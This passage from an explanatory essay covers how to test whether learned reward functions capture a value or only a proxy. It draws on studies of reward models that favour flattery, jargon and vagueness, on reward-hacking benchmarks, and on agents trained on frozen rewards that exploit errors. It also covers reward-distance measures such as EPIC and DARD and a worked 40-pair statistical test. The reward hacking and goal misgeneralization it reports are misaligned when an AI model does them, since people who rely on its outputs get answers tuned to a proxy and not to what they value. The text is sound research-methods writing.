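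Tests on learned reward functions themselves are more recent and mostly concern text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) chose five features that might serve as proxies for a good answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to contain more of it. The model then rewrote each result to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

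Across the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models did so more than half the time. The reward models tended to choose answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of 0.36), while people were slightly less likely to choose them (−0.12).

These figures also need a baseline. If 70% of people preferred the plainer answer in every pair, a majority of three would choose it 78% of the time, so a model that always picked the more popular answer would still disagree with 22% of the majority votes. People liked lists too, so the reward models' preference for them is not clear evidence of bias. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases.

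The jargon result favours the proxy view over the verdict view. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Such a small lead could arise because better answers tend to use more technical terms. When the researchers varied the jargon and tried to keep the rest the same, the models' scores favoured jargon much more than people's choices did. But the people judging these new answers weren't the ones who had rated the training data, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

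Retraining on edited pairs, in which the version with more of the feature was marked as worse, reduced the disagreement to 32.5%. The new pairs covered the same five features as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other features.

Newer benchmarks use conflict pairs too. *HARVE* (2026) introduces *RewardHackBench*, which has 1,203 pairs that match a good answer with a flawed one, including answers that cite fake authorities or hide errors under polished writing. *RightDiff* (2026) uses RM-Bench, in which some answers contain planted errors and others have a polished style, so a reward model does well only if it scores substance above style. In many of these pairs the right choice doesn't depend on taste, because one answer contains a planted error.

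It is hard to change one attribute of a text and leave everything else as it was. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such ideal edits intractable and uses a language model to approximate them. The job is easier for an engineer who works with rides, because a moving simulator can replay exactly the same motion with and without a lorry ahead, as van Elburg and colleagues did with their pedestrian.

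### Training a fresh agent

Conflict pairs can reveal only the proxies that somebody has thought of. To look for others, an engineer freezes the reward function, trains an agent on it from scratch and watches what the agent does. The agent can find proxies nobody thought of because it searches for whatever the reward function scores highly.

In their test with the running robot HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues learned ten reward functions per setting, each from 2,000 comparisons, and trained five new agents on each function. The original agents trained for 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the setting. Those that trained for longer performed better, but the new agents trained on their reward functions performed worse, so judging the reward functions by the original agents' performance would have ranked them backwards.

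McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward function works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has taught one agent a behaviour without learning a reward. They are cautious about how widely the result holds. The true reward in HalfCheetah is nearly a weighted sum of things the robot observes, and they saw no such decline in a 10-by-10 grid world. A program also supplied all the comparisons.

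*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) had reported a starker case in a simple maze. An agent scored −5.43 when it trained together with a reward function learned from expert demonstrations, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the frozen function averaged −27.3, whereas those trained on a reward function learned from comparisons scored −5.57.

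The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) froze reward functions that its method had corrected and trained new agents on them for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. The new agents were nearly optimal in all three, but in glucose monitoring they got worse when trained for much longer than the original agent. The engineer should therefore keep training after the car first drives well.

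The new car's faults can help her choose between the views. If it tailgates smoothly, the reward function probably contains something like low jerk. If it keeps a good gap but sways, it has a fault that video raters can't see. If it drives in circles, the reward function may have an arbitrary error in a region nobody rated, which supports none of the three views. She also has to check, as Tien and colleagues did, that the reward function scores the bad agent above a good one. If it doesn't, the training itself may have failed.

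An agent can drive well even if its reward function is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the reward function ranks A first but C second. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The engineer could reduce this risk by training on several sets of roads, some with the best option closed.

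### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues wanted a test that needs no new agent. Subtracting one reward function from another won't do, because two functions can differ in every number and still favour the same behaviour. One might be double the other, or might include potential shaping, the additions that cancel over a run. Their measure, EPIC (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first puts each function in a standard form:

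$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ an action and $s'$ the next state, while $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. The average over random draws removes any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

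Equivalent functions have a distance of 0 and exactly opposed ones a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5.

The measured distance between a reward function and the true reward depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot that it scores higher than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on moves from an expert agent, which never went to that spot, but 0.397 on moves from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, so the small distance measured on the expert's moves was badly misleading.

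EPIC's random draws cause another problem because they include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room in an instant. A learned reward function was not trained on such moves and may return any number for them. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) propose dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which uses a model of how the world moves to draw only moves that are roughly possible. They compared DARD with EPIC on a simulated robot arm.

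| How the reward function was learned | EPIC distance from the true reward | DARD distance from the true reward | Return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward values for single moves | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the function learned from comparisons as closer to the true reward, although the agent trained on it did far worse. DARD ranks the functions correctly, but Wulfe and colleagues warn that it is unreliable when all the moves available at a moment earn nearly the same reward. Comfort may be such a case, since a ride hardly changes from one hundredth of a second to the next. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, so a small distance doesn't always guarantee that optimising the wrong function loses little.

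Comfort poses a more basic problem because both measures require comparison with a true reward, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing many learned reward functions with one another and trusting the largest group that agrees. That would remove arbitrary errors, but if every network had learned to reward low jerk instead of comfort, the largest group would reward low jerk too.

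The engineer can still use these measures because she has a formula for jerk, even though she has none for comfort. If her learned function is very close to minus jerk over a sample that includes smooth tailgating, she has found the proxy. She can also measure the distance between a function trained on video ratings and one trained on ratings from inside the car to see how much the raters' position matters.

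### Raters with a better view

These methods can show whether a model learned what the raters value or only how they rate, but only if someone is better placed to judge than the original raters were. If the raters scored car rides from video, for example, the better judges would be people who sit in the car.

The same people should both ride in the car and watch the rides on video, since different people might disagree for reasons unrelated to their position. Agrawal and colleagues did the same when they had each participant judge robots from above and from nearby. Half could ride first and half watch first. The engineer then picks out pairs of rides that people rank one way on video and the opposite way in the car, such as a swaying ride that looks better on video and a steady one that feels better in the car. She gives these pairs to a reward function trained only on video scores.

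If the model's scores match the raters' verdict on the video, it has learned that verdict. Scores that instead match the experience of the people in the car would go beyond the model's own labels and would be the most striking evidence that ratings can pass on a value. A network that starts without any representation of comfort is unlikely to produce such scores. A large pretrained model might, if the misleading videos were rare in its training data.

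A better-placed rater of fairness knows who did the work and what everyone agreed to, but has no share in the money. A manager from another department who has read the timesheets might qualify. More access doesn't always make a rater better, though, because the workers who know most about the job also have the most to gain.

### Forty pairs

Suppose the engineer collects 40 conflict pairs. Each sets a smooth ride with a short gap against a slightly jerkier ride with a long gap, and passengers prefer the long gap every time. If the reward function's choices have nothing to do with the gap or the jerk, it should choose the long gap about 20 times. The probability of 27 or more choices in one direction or the other is

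$$2\sum_{k=27}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\frac{1}{2^{40}}\approx 0.038$$

With 26 it would be 0.081. So she needs at least 27 choices one way to reject chance at the usual two-sided 5% level.

She collects a second set of 40 pairs with equal jerk, in which the same people prefer one ride when they are in the car and the other when they watch on video.

| Set of pairs | If it learned comfort | If it learned low jerk | If it learned the video verdict |
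|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap against long gap | 27 or more for the long gap | 13 or fewer | 27 or more |
| Car against video | 27 or more for the choice made in the car | About 20 | 13 or fewer |

In the gap pairs, 27 or more choices of the long gap count against low jerk but don't distinguish comfort from the video verdict. Thirteen or fewer count against comfort. They also count against the verdict if the video raters do prefer the long gap, which she should confirm by asking them. In the car-and-video pairs, 27 or more choices that match the one made in the car count against the verdict, and 13 or fewer support it.

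A result between 14 and 26 out of 40 is inconclusive. If the reward function would choose the long gap in 70% of all such pairs, a test of 40 pairs has about a 30% chance of missing that preference. If the true figure is 60%, the chance of missing it is nearly 80%. Detecting a small preference takes several hundred pairs.

The pairs must also differ from one another, since forty versions of one lorry on one road are closer to one case than to forty. The test describes only the network tested, which always gives the same answer to the same pair. Another network trained from a different random start may behave differently. The engineer should also count each kind of pair separately, because a total of 30 out of 40 could come from perfect scores on lorries, cyclists and amber lights and a complete failure on sharp bends.

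Even 40 out of 40 would rule out only the proxies that the pairs tested. The formula 3 × gap, which fitted the passenger's three rides perfectly, always gives the ride with the longer gap a higher score. To rule it out, the engineer needs pairs in which the worse ride has the longer gap, such as one where the car stays ten seconds back but brakes roughly.

A maze experiment shows how easily a tester can miss a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined agents that seemed to prefer shape. When offered a green line and a red line, the agents that favoured red also tended to choose the red line over the yellow gem. Yellow on a screen mixes red and green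 light, and these agents had apparently learned to look for the red part, so they passed a test for shape by following colour.

### The missing answer key

The designers of CoinRun knew that the coin was the goal, and Hwang and colleagues knew that the larger cube was the right one. The engineer has no such known answers for her 40 pairs. She counts the long gap as correct because passengers prefer it, and if comfort is tacit, she can't check their preference against a rule. Her evidence about the value therefore also consists of human verdicts, though from people better placed to judge.

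The test isn't circular as long as the passengers' verdicts are independent of the training ratings and less prone to the error the test is meant to detect. Passengers can correct a mistake about sway that comes from watching a screen, but not a mistake that everyone in a car makes. A passenger's later choice of car can help with that second kind of mistake because it doesn't depend on her mood during the ride, although price and habit also affect it.

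Human judgement may also change in unusual cases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) discusses how the features and concepts a system relies on can shift as the world changes, and applies this idea to values too. Suppose a passenger sleeps through a ride with three near misses. On ordinary rides, what feels pleasant is almost always what she would approve of if she knew everything, but on this ride the two differ. One passenger may call the ride comfortable because she felt nothing, while another may call it comfortable and then change her mind after seeing the recording. Neither is mistaken, so a reward function's agreement with one of them doesn't count as passing or failing the test.

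The engineer can check how reliable her answer key is by having people judge each pair twice, some weeks apart, and by comparing different people's answers. If she keeps only the pairs that people judge consistently, her key will be reliable, but she will tend to lose the strangest cases, which are the most likely to distinguish the three views. She could instead keep all the pairs and judge the reward function by how often people agree with each other. If two passengers agree on 30 of the 40 pairs, a reward function that matches one of them on 30 has done as well as the other passenger, and its ten misses are not evidence that it learned the wrong thing.
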